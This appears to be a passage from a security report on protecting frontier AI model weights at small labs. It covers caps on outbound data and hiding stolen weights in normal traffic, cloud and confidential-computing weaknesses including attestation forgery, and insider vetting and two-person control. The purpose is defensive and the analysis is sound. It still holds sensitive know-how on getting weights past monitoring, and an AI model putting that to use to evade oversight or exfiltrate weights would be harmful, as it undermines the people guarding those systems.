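A service that sends out a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes of text. Its cap on outgoing data has to be at least that high, so the cap alone would allow two terabytes of weights to leave in half a day.4 terabytes a day is realistic for a large company. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post about Rinberg and colleagues' research, estimates OpenAI's output at roughly 1 terabyte of text a day, and a reader's reply suggests 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre for the largest services.

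An attacker couldn't use all of that capacity, because customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving. The attacker would have to hide the weights in normal traffic. If 1% of the traffic could carry stolen data unnoticed, copying out the full file would take 50 days, and the 4-bit version would take 25. A cap can therefore still help a large company, but only if its monitoring catches the theft within weeks.

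Compression could allow a tighter cap, since text compresses far more than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues used small language models adapted to particular subjects to compress chatbot answers to about 9% of their original size without losing a word. That would reduce 4 terabytes a day to 360 gigabytes and extend the minimum time needed to steal the weights from half a day to between five and six days. Asking the model to shorten its own answers reduced mathematics and coding responses to about 3% of their original size.

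In a more extreme method, a weaker model outside the protected area asks a stronger model inside it ten yes-or-no questions, and the answers total only 10 bits. But on harder tests this closed just 7 to 38% of the performance gap between the two models, so it can't yet replace a normal service.

A lab without customers can avoid most of this difficulty. The same post estimates that a research team's model queries and coding agents produce about 0.7 gigabytes of output a day, based on figures from around twenty people in AI safety. This rough estimate suggests that a small team could work under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, which would be thousands of times too low for a large public service. Such a lab can also use an air gap, which an online service can't. A startup without customers gets these security advantages without hiring anyone.

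A model can't stay air-gapped once the lab puts it online. The benefit of the cap declines more gradually. A gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens, enough for 250,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 25,000 people asking ten questions a day. That could cover a trial with selected customers but not a popular chatbot.

A lab can keep its best model isolated in the enclave by training a weaker model and selling access to that one from separate servers. This puts the lab at a commercial disadvantage, because customers will compare the weaker model with rivals' best. A startup that has promised investors a frontier product may struggle to maintain this arrangement.

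A lab with no customers can also lose this advantage. Suppose it runs 10,000 AI agents in its enclave, each producing 50 tokens a second, and sends all their output to the wider network. That is about 173 gigabytes a day, enough traffic for an attacker to smuggle out a two-terabyte model in under twelve days. The Standard's cap is meant for cases where the weights are much larger than the outputs, and the Standard calls for other controls where they aren't.

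The lab can reduce outbound traffic by keeping the agents' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only results. It can also have the strongest model write plans for weaker models to carry out outside the enclave. Still, a lab automating its research should measure this traffic before relying on a cap.

### What isolation costs a research lab

The Standard bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves. Researchers often find a bug by changing a line of code, running the program and looking at the result. Six such attempts might take an hour on an ordinary cluster, but six days if each one had to wait until the next day for testing and a signature.

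Researchers can avoid some of these delays by testing ideas on small models first and entering the enclave only for the large ones. This works less well for problems that appear only at full scale, which tend to do the most harm if left unsolved.

Many standard tools would also have to change. According to RAND, popular software for debugging and for studying model internals gives users full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rules unless those users work on an isolated network. At SL4, the most widely used machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on a lot of outside code. A startup would have to take engineers away from research to build replacements, whereas a large company can assign a team to do it. An air gap would also cut researchers off from outside coding assistants, so the lab would have to run its own model or an open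 one on the isolated network.

Many researchers have good reasons to want direct access, such as studying how the model represents a concept, making it run faster or finding out why a training run failed. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to use the limited server, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network and 20 to make copies. These limits would restrict a large company, but SSI could give almost all its staff direct access without exceeding them.

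A low head count therefore isn't evidence that a small lab is secure. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. In a lab of sixty, limiting direct access to ten people would be more meaningful. The other researchers would depend on those ten for some of their experiments, and the ten would become obvious targets for recruitment or blackmail.

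Training across several sites may become impossible. The machines in a training run repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For a model with two trillion parameters, one full set of gradients at 2 bytes each is 4 terabytes, which would take 4,000 days to send at 1 gigabyte a day. A courier could drive the same data across a city in an hour, an average of about 9 gigabits per second, but an hour per exchange is too slow for ordinary training.

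The SL5 Task Force suggests that some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might work with data exchanged once a day on physical drives, but calls the idea speculative. A startup with all its machines in one building would lose little under this rule. One that gets chips from several suppliers, as SSI does, may have to choose a single site for each large training run.

Isolation also makes it expensive to respond to an attack. A lab that suspects an intruder in the cluster may have to stop a training run and leave costly machines idle while it investigates. A startup with only one large run under way would have to stop most of its work, so its managers would be under pressure to wait for stronger evidence.

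Nobody has published a measurement of how much these measures slow a lab down, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the ones that would reduce productivity the most. A lab can at least introduce a cap on outbound data gradually. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the company's outbound limits as preliminary and said that introducing them had forced it to learn how data left its systems. Anthropic planned to lower the limits over time and thought that air-gapped networks might eventually be necessary. A startup could also begin by measuring its traffic, and it has far fewer data flows to trace.

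### What the SL5 Task Force has not settled

The Standard gives no figure for the outbound cap. It lists the threshold under *Open Questions*, as something that depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. A lab that wants a number now has to choose its own safety margin, and that choice can make the difference between 2,000 days and 200.

The Task Force is also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with encryption devices from two suppliers in series. If none can, the rule about physical drives will stay, along with its limits on training across sites. The Task Force hasn't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building either. A startup choosing a site should therefore leave space for the stricter options, because planning a separate room is much easier than adding one around a running cluster.

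The hardest open questions concern the chips. The Task Force doesn't know whether accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, will meet its security requirements in time. It is also unsure whether a lab can verify that approved operations don't combine to leak the weights during normal training and research. The Standard urges labs to talk to chipmakers while designs can still change. A startup that buys a small share of a chipmaker's output has little influence over those designs, so it will probably have to build its enclave around whatever the largest customers obtain.

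## Renting computers from a cloud provider

Many small labs would have to build their enclave on a cloud provider's machines. SSI, for example, uses TPU chips in Google's cloud. The provider's staff run the building, the network and the software that the lab's own software runs on, and a thief who controls any of these may not need to break into the lab to steal the weights.

Renting also makes a cap on outbound data harder to enforce. The provider owns the network equipment, so any of its administrators who can set the cap can also raise it. To keep the provider's staff from bypassing the cap, a lab needs its own device on the only outbound connection, and it has to trust the provider's assurance that there is no other connection.

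### Who controls what

Cloud companies call their arrangement with customers shared responsibility. The provider looks after the building, the machines and the host software, which divides each machine among customers by running their virtual machines (simulated computers that behave like separate ones). Customers look after whatever they run inside them. For a lab guarding weights, the division looks roughly like this:

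| | Provider's part | Startup's part | What the startup can't check for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Guards, locks, repairs | Choosing the site | Who has touched its machines |
| Host software and firmware | Installing and updating both | Demanding proof of what is running, where the hardware can supply it | Flaws that nobody has published |
| Network | Switches and links between machines | Encrypting its traffic and limiting what leaves | How the provider has configured the switches |
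| Encryption keys | Keys for its own login and management systems | Keys for the weights, if it chooses to hold them | Whether someone has stolen the provider's keys |
| Administrators | Hiring and supervising staff and contractors | Its own accounts and approval rules | Who the provider's administrators are and where they work |
| Logs | Recording activity on the platform | Buying detailed logs, copying them elsewhere and writing alerts | Whether the records are complete |

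The startup gets guards, host updates and a round-the-clock security team from the provider, none of which a lab of sixty people could easily supply itself. But the provider won't stop the lab from giving an account too many permissions or leaving a checkpoint in a public folder.

Encrypted storage doesn't stop the provider from reading a model's weights while the model is running. On an ordinary rented machine, whoever controls the host software, another customer with enough privileges, or someone with physical access could read the weights (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

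In July, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It warns that another customer might break out of a virtual machine into the host, or find remnants of a previous customer's data in an accelerator's memory if the provider hasn't cleared it properly. It also describes a "trust dilemma" between users, model owners and data-centre operators, each of whom needs protection from the others. A lab with no users still has to resolve this dilemma with the operator.

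The draft treats firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, as one of the most significant threats. Each server has a small management processor that lets administrators remotely restart it, change how it boots and install new firmware. This processor runs independently of the operating system, so security software the lab installs may not detect an intruder there. Malicious firmware can also survive a new operating system and a replacement hard drive.

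Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards. Their draft, which was open for comment until 25 September, covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to separate work. It recommends measures such as continuous logging, human approval for critical actions and confidential computing. It sets no thresholds or tests, so a startup can't yet expect much from a contract that requires compliance with it, but can use it as a list of questions for a provider.

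### Confidential computing, step by step

With confidential computing, a lab should no longer have to trust the provider's host software or the people who run it. Nvidia publishes few details of its version. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by experimenting on an H100, from the generation of accelerators before Blackwell. It works roughly as follows:

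1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each accelerator. Only a security processor inside the chip can read it, and a certificate from Nvidia confirms that the chip is genuine.
2. When the accelerator starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of its internal software before running it.
3. The lab's own software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, which comes from Intel or AMD. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host software never receives.
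4. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
5. The accelerator blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its controls.
6. The accelerator signs a report on the software it is running, and the main processor signs another on the virtual machine. This is called attestation. The lab checks both signatures and compares the reports with the values it expects.
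7. If everything matches, the lab sends the key that decrypts the weights. The weights then travel to the accelerator in encrypted form, and it decrypts them inside its protected memory.

The lab should keep the key that decrypts the weights outside the provider's systems until the sixth step succeeds. Otherwise the provider could decrypt the stored file without following the other steps.

Gu and colleagues tested the fifth step by trying to read about 4.2 million control addresses from the host. Nearly all returned zeros or errors, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has published little about what these addresses do. They also found that although commands were encrypted, the host could see unencrypted details about some of them and might be able to repeat or reorder them. They couldn't confirm how well Nvidia protects the route that carries the weights, because the software that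 handles it is closed-source.

Blackwell extends the protection to several accelerators at once by encrypting the links between them. On the H100 these links were unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), so chips had to go through the host to communicate securely. That paper also says Blackwell encrypts the accelerator's memory, whereas *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the memory as blocked off from the host but not encrypted. The difference would matter mainly to an attacker who could open the chip package and probe it, and Nvidia doesn't claim to stop such an attacker.

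### What it costs in speed

Estimates of how much confidential computing slows models down vary widely. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1 to 3% when running models on well-configured Blackwell B200 accelerators, while Yin and Wang measured 13 to 27% on the newer B300. Software settings seem to explain much of the gap. Badly configured systems lost 30 to 40% in Asad and Grunseid's tests, and changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of Yin and Wang's tests. All four researchers work for companies that specialise in confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs.

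A research lab will care more about training, which Asad and Grunseid found to be 10 to 13% slower on eight accelerators. At that rate, a ninety-day run would take 100 to 103 days. But those eight accelerators were in one server, and a frontier training run needs thousands, spread over many servers. Neither study measured how much protecting traffic between servers slows training, so a lab can't yet predict the slowdown for a full-scale run.

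Confidential mode also disables some of Nvidia's tools for finding out why a program runs slowly, because they could leak protected data. Engineers would need to tune their code on unprotected machines first, using a model whose theft would do the lab little harm.

### What the lab still has to trust

Nvidia's protection depends on the server's main processor. The SL5 Standard's *Security Architecture Overview* lists this dependence among Blackwell's shortcomings. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks rely on the processor's confidential computing features, whereas SL5 calls for an accelerator that can shut out the host by itself. An attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine therefore also gets past the accelerator's defences. The document mentions a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that doesn't rely on the main processor, but a lab can't add it to chips it rents.

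The provider also controls the links between accelerators. On the B300, host software programs the switches that connect them. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check whether the links are healthy, but can't verify the software that configured them or the routes it chose. The customer therefore has no proof of where its traffic goes, though encryption should limit what anyone could learn from diverted traffic.

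All of these findings concern Nvidia's accelerators. A lab that rents Google's TPUs, as SSI does, would need similar evidence from Google, which both designs the chips and runs the cloud. When a lab rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider, the signed report comes from a chipmaker separate from that provider, whereas a lab using TPUs would be relying on Google to vouch for its own cloud. Google also trains its own frontier models, which makes it a competitor of SSI.

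Physical attacks are the largest exclusion. Intel (2025) says its protection does not cover attacks that use a device inserted between the processor and its memory, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD's does not either. This exclusion is more worrying because such attacks are not difficult. Earlier work estimated that the equipment cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and ordinary tools.

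Researchers extracted the secret key that a fully updated Intel server uses to sign its attestation reports. This let them forge reports and pass Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection. A lab that received such a forgery would send the attacker the key that decrypts its weights. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix this in current processors with an update.

The data centre's guards don't fully solve this problem, because an attacker could take a signing key from a server of their own and use it to forge reports for machines elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept reports only from specific processors they know are in a secure place. With the provider's help, a startup that rents the same few thousand machines for months could keep a list of these processors, but this would be much harder for one that rents whatever machines are free.

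### Attacks that need no physical access

Other attacks use only software, and confidential computing is supposed to withstand attacks of that kind. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host could read and change the protected memory of virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. The researchers disclosed the attack in April and said it succeeds every time, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*).

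A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) described an attack on the first AMD processors to offer this form of protection. The attack extracted the secret from which those processors derive their signing keys, which lets an attacker make a server with old, vulnerable firmware appear fully updated. A lab can refuse to use that generation of processor, but only if someone on its staff follows this research and knows which processors the provider has assigned to the lab.

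In September, researchers disclosed DDRop, a hardware attack on Intel's and AMD's confidential computing protections (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The same article reports that AMD's first fixes for two other flaws, Mior and Skyfall, were dated 12 August, but that AMD planned to send the accompanying firmware to server makers only in November and December. Cloud customers then also have to wait for their provider to install the firmware, so a known flaw may stay open for months.

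Researchers published at least three serious attacks in six months, and a state may know of others it has not published. Confidential computing is still worth having, because without it any sufficiently privileged administrator at the provider could copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing would force the administrator to find a working attack on the hardware, which should stop a curious or bribed employee with ordinary skills. But an intelligence service could supply the missing skills to an agent on the provider's staff, so the lab shouldn't rely on confidential computing as its only barrier between the provider and the weights.

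### Is a giant provider safer?

The main argument for renting from a giant provider is that security depends on staff, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have far more security employees than a small lab has employees. They can replace vulnerable hardware across whole regions and compare attacks on thousands of customers. They also run separate regions for government work, and Amazon says that only US citizens on US soil operate its GovCloud regions. Before using such a region, a startup would have to find out whether it qualifies and whether the region has enough accelerators for a large training run.

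The theft of a Microsoft signing key is the best-documented counterevidence. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which show that a user has logged in. With that key and a separate flaw, it could forge tokens for almost any account on Microsoft's email service.

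Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, and the key should have worked only for consumer accounts, not business or government ones. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Nine months after discovering the theft, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had got the key.

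The flaws were Microsoft's, so customers could not have prevented this, and a startup with excellent security would have been just as exposed. The group took email rather than model weights, but a lab that relies only on the provider's login to control access to its weight enclave would be open to the same kind of attack. The lab should also require something the provider can't issue, such as a physical security key that the lab's own system checks.

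The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written a custom alert based on a log of who opened which messages, which was available only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway and called Microsoft the next day. A startup can copy this approach cheaply by buying the detailed logs and making someone responsible for following up alerts. Otherwise it will depend on the provider to notice an intrusion.

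The Board found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, so a startup learns little about a provider's security from its size alone. Joyce (2024), who served on the Board, reports in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft has since made significant efforts to replace outdated systems and improve basic security. After the State Department alerted it, Microsoft also identified the other victims in about ten days, which few smaller companies could have done.

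Government-grade cloud services have also had security problems. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. US-based staff with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entered commands for the engineers but often lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful one. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work. ProPublica found a serious exposure but no known theft. The episode still shows why a startup should ask where a provider's support engineers work and who checks their commands, even when it buys a government-grade service.

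A giant provider is probably the safer choice for a startup that would otherwise run an ordinary cluster with two or three security staff. The provider's guards, monitoring and rapid updates are likely to outweigh the added exposure when the attackers are criminals or routine state operations. The advantage is less clear when a state makes the attack a top priority. Storm-0558 and its predecessors have pursued cloud companies and authentication keys for years, because one success can give them access to many customers' systems.

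### Smaller providers and owned machines

A well-funded startup may have more bargaining power with a specialist AI cloud such as CoreWeave, which concentrates on renting out accelerators, than with the largest cloud providers. A contract worth several hundred million dollars is a small part of the largest providers' business, but it could make a lab one of a specialist's biggest customers. The lab might then obtain its own data hall, a named list of administrators and control over its network equipment.

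However, a specialist provider has fewer people to defend its systems, and outsiders know less about how well it defends them. Some providers also rent out whole machines without host software between the customer and the hardware. This removes one layer that an attacker could exploit, but it gives each customer deeper access to the machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a customer with full access to a server can attack the firmware that starts it, and the next customer would then receive a server with compromised firmware. A startup should insist on new or dedicated machines, or on proof that the provider has checked and reinstalled the firmware.

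A startup that owns its hardware is no longer exposed to a cloud provider's other customers or administrators, but it has to hire administrators of its own. As an invented example, suppose a lab that rents has a 3% chance each year of losing its weights through the provider and a 10% chance of losing them through its own mistakes. If the two risks are independent, its total risk is 12.7%. Owning the machines is safer only if the lab can keep its own risk below 12.7% while doing all the work the provider used to do. A lab with few security staff could easily fail to do that and end up worse off.

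An owner can't simply follow an established security standard either. The Foundation for American Innovation examined the case of a data centre with one owner and one user, and found that the common standards were not designed for AI training. It advises starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where accelerators need different ones. It also recommends treating the management network as the most sensitive, because an intruder there could spread through the whole cluster. Purchased hardware can also be tampered with before delivery.

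A startup could also own the machines, or rent them exclusively for several years, and keep them in a separate hall of a provider's data centre. The provider would supply power, cooling and perimeter guards, while the startup controlled the management passwords, the encryption keys and the equipment on the outgoing network line. Far fewer people at the provider could then reach the weights, and the startup would not have to run a building.

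A renter that aims for SL5 needs some arrangement of this kind. The *Security Architecture Overview* lets only people who have passed the strictest level of vetting enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may never enter alone. A provider can't apply that rule in a hall where its technicians come and go to repair other customers' machines.

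## Staff: vetting, access and monitoring

A lab that runs its own machines still has to trust the people it hires to run them. A state may plant an agent among the applicants or recruit an existing employee. To reduce this risk, a lab can vet people before giving them access, limit what any one person can do alone, and monitor those who have access.

### What an employer may find out

A lab can confirm a candidate's identity, degrees and past jobs, read court records, call references, and ask about debts, travel and foreign contacts, but it can't search intelligence files. A government may know that a candidate's former business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, while the lab sees only the name of an ordinary company on a CV.

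California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, also restricts how employers use outside investigators. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that orders an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. An agent who read the report could learn what had aroused suspicion. But the rules also protect innocent candidates, who can find and correct the mistake if an investigator has confused them with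 someone else.

These duties apply to reports from outside firms. A large company may have its own investigators, but a lab of sixty people will almost certainly have to hire a firm.

Discrimination law also limits vetting. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with 15 or more staff from rejecting people because of national origin, and immigration law restricts discrimination by citizenship status. Both have exceptions for jobs where a law, an executive order or a government contract imposes security requirements. A startup with no government work may not qualify for these exceptions, however valuable its weights are.

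Government vetting has gaps too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Some of them said that the ordinary US clearance process ignores much publicly available information and can miss a criminal record when someone moves to another county. A lab could search public sources more thoroughly, but it wouldn't know what intelligence agencies know. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists vetting help among the services that agencies may offer AI companies. An agency could then give a lab a recommendation without revealing the sensitive details behind it.

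### Five tiers of vetting

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. The level depends on how much access the job has to protected models and critical systems, and the lab reviews it every year.

| Level | Checks | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and monitoring |
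| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the employee and with references | Also to follow two-person rules and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The form, a "Private SF-86", is modelled on the long questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances fill in. The lab uses only sources that a private company may lawfully consult. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close tracking of activity in restricted systems at SenL-5.

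The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens at each higher level, to 13 months at SenL-5. By comparison, the rules for US government cloud services call for a new investigation in the fifth year of a top secret clearance, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Personnel Screening*. The government has been replacing such periodic reviews with continuous automated checks, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*.

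If a lab with sixty staff put everyone at SenL-5, it would have to rescreen about 55 people a year, or more than one a week. If a foreign service recruited someone at a random point in the cycle, the next check would still be six and a half months away on average, and it might not uncover a bribe or a threat.

A small lab might well have to vet nearly all its staff to SenL-5, the highest level. Staff can use the isolated network only from inside the protected areas, where anyone below that level needs an escort. A large company can keep most of its staff outside these areas, but in a lab of sixty, perhaps fifty people work on the models. Any of them below SenL-5 would need a colleague to escort them all day.

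California law also limits the restrictions a lab can place on staff after they leave, because it voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. A custodian could join a rival the day after leaving. They would still have to keep the lab's secrets, but the lab would have few ways to check that they did.

The Standard expresses doubt that private vetting is enough to stop a top-priority state operation and lists this as an open question. A later version of the control, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two options. A lab could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to approve, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Or it could use the five private levels, which don't need government participation but would work much better with government information.

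The paper also leaves open how to give equivalent screening to non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices. This is an immediate problem for SSI, which has an office in Tel Aviv. It is also unclear how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow.

### How the number of people changes the risk

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access to the weights has an independent 0.5% chance per year of becoming a thief. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one thief within a year is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The last column shows the chance of at least two, which matters when a theft needs an accomplice.

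| People with access | At least one thief | At least two thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 14% | 1% |
| 60 | 26% | 4% |
| 300 | 78% | 44% |

On these numbers, a small lab has a large advantage, but it shrinks over time. Over five years, a staff of thirty has a 53% chance of including at least one thief, while a staff of three hundred would almost certainly include one.

The model fits employees who decide to steal on their own, out of greed or anger. It fits state recruitment much less well, because a state picks its target first. Suppose a state approaches twenty people at the lab it has chosen, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing. The state has a 64% chance of recruiting at least one, whether 30 or 300 people at the lab have access. For the smaller lab, the average risk per person is 3.3%, more than six times the original figure. The larger lab may still be somewhat worse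 off, because the state can look for the twenty most vulnerable people among 300.

Small labs also tend to give access to a larger share of their staff. Suppose a lab of 60 people gives access to half its staff (30 people) and a company of 3,000 gives access to 2% (60 people). The chance that at least one person with access is a thief is then 14% at the small lab and 26% at the large one, a much smaller gap than their total head counts suggest. The large company could close the gap by removing access from 30 people, only 1% of its staff.

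The risks that individual employees pose aren't independent. Harris and Harris describe researchers who recommend and hire people from their own social circles with little thought for national security. An agent hired this way can recommend another agent. People who joined a lab because they share strong views about AI might also decide together that leaking a model is right. But colleagues in a team of thirty may notice when someone suddenly has money or starts working odd hours, though this only helps if they are willing to report a friend.

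### Two-person control and monitoring

Two-person control requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action, such as copying the weights. Because a theft then needs two thieves, the yearly risk in the simple model falls from 14% to 1% for thirty people, but only from 78% to 44% for three hundred. The rule therefore cuts a small lab's risk by a much larger proportion.

A two-person rule is less effective if a thief can recruit a colleague. If a lone thief has a 20% chance of doing so, the risk of theft among thirty people rises from 1% to about 3.6%. A thief may not need a willing accomplice if colleagues approve requests without reading them. The Standard requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in every operation on the weights and suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

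A lab also needs spare custodians to follow the rule. If each custodian is away 15% of the time, a lab with only two would have both available on 72% of days. With three, at least two would be available on 94% of days, and with four, on almost 99%. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take at least nine people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A lab without customers can avoid most of this extra staffing by allowing sensitive operations only in office hours.

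Four custodians would therefore be enough for a small research lab. On the 0.5% assumption, the chance that at least one became a thief in a given year would be about 2%. But the lab also has to separate duties. The person who writes code for the weight enclave shouldn't approve it, and whoever administers the machines shouldn't be the only person reading their logs. A lab with three security engineers will soon run out of people for these roles. Researchers can approve some requests, but they need enough training to recognise a dangerous one, and they may resent the interruptions.

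Small private organisations can run strict personnel security procedures. Public Technical Identifiers, which operates the master signing key for the internet's domain name system, does most of its key management by hand. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) calls for strict personnel security and relies on two-person rules. A lab has a harder task because its chips have to read the weights constantly, whereas a signing key can stay locked away most of the time.

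Monitoring can catch insider threats that vetting missed. According to the US standards agency's guidance, which the Standard builds on, a pattern of resentment and conflict with colleagues precedes some insider crimes. The guidance recommends combining personnel records with technical logs, but warns that this raises privacy concerns. The Standard calls for information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security staff to work together on insider threats. In a startup, two or three people may do all of these jobs, and they may be friends with the person they are investigating.

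Thieves are so rare among staff that most alarms will be false. Suppose a monitoring system flags 90% of thieves but also 10% of innocent staff each year. In a team of thirty, where each person has a 0.5% chance of being a thief in a given year, it would flag about three innocent people a year and one thief about every seven years. There would be roughly 22 false alarms for each correct one, enough to include most of the team. A lab should therefore respond to an alert by quietly checking the logs, and suspend someone's access only if there is further evidence.

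Founders need to follow the same rules as everyone else. If a founder can order an engineer to copy the weights, a state can get around two-person control by pressuring or impersonating the founder.

### Thefts and false hires

The fullest public account of an insider theft at a frontier AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the trial evidence described in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The documents covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

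By June 2022, Ding was secretly discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 was founding another company in China. Ding stayed at Google for about eight months after the uploads ended. In December 2023, Ding downloaded the documents to a personal computer and resigned less than two weeks later. A requirement to report second jobs, like the one at SenL-3, is meant to expose such arrangements, but a thief can lie, so Google would have had to find the Chinese companies itself.

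In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

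On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. The US State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

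The judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still got thousands of pages out of one of the world's largest technology companies. An insider with professional training and a state's help would be more careful. But Ding took documents rather than weights, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to protect know-how than of whether an employee could get a terabyte file past a cap on outbound data.

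Prison sentences vary too much to be a reliable deterrent, and they come long after the information has gone. The Justice Department announced that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, including technology for detecting missile launches, received 46 months.

Rivals can gain from insider theft as well. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, accusing the engineer of copying confidential material about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. This is only xAI's account, but the alleged method would work equally well for a state. In both cases, some of the copying happened, or allegedly happened, shortly before the employee left, so a lab should review recent downloads as soon as someone resigns.

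North Korea has used false identities to place remote workers in technology companies. KnowBe4, which sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean software engineer who used a stolen identity to pose as an American. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check. The new hire's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. A year later, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for hosting laptops that helped North Korean workers pose as US-based staff at more than 300 companies.

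These workers mostly aim to earn wages for their government, but the same method could get a spy inside a lab. A background check is little help if it investigates the real person whose identity the applicant stole. A small lab can cheaply counter identity theft by interviewing every candidate in person, checking original identity documents and having new staff work in the office. These steps wouldn't stop an agent who applies under their own name with a real doctorate.

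### Foreign-born researchers

A lab can't solve the problem by hiring only Americans. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that labs have many non-US technical staff whom they may be unable to replace. A startup competing for a few dozen exceptional researchers is even less able to exclude most of the field.

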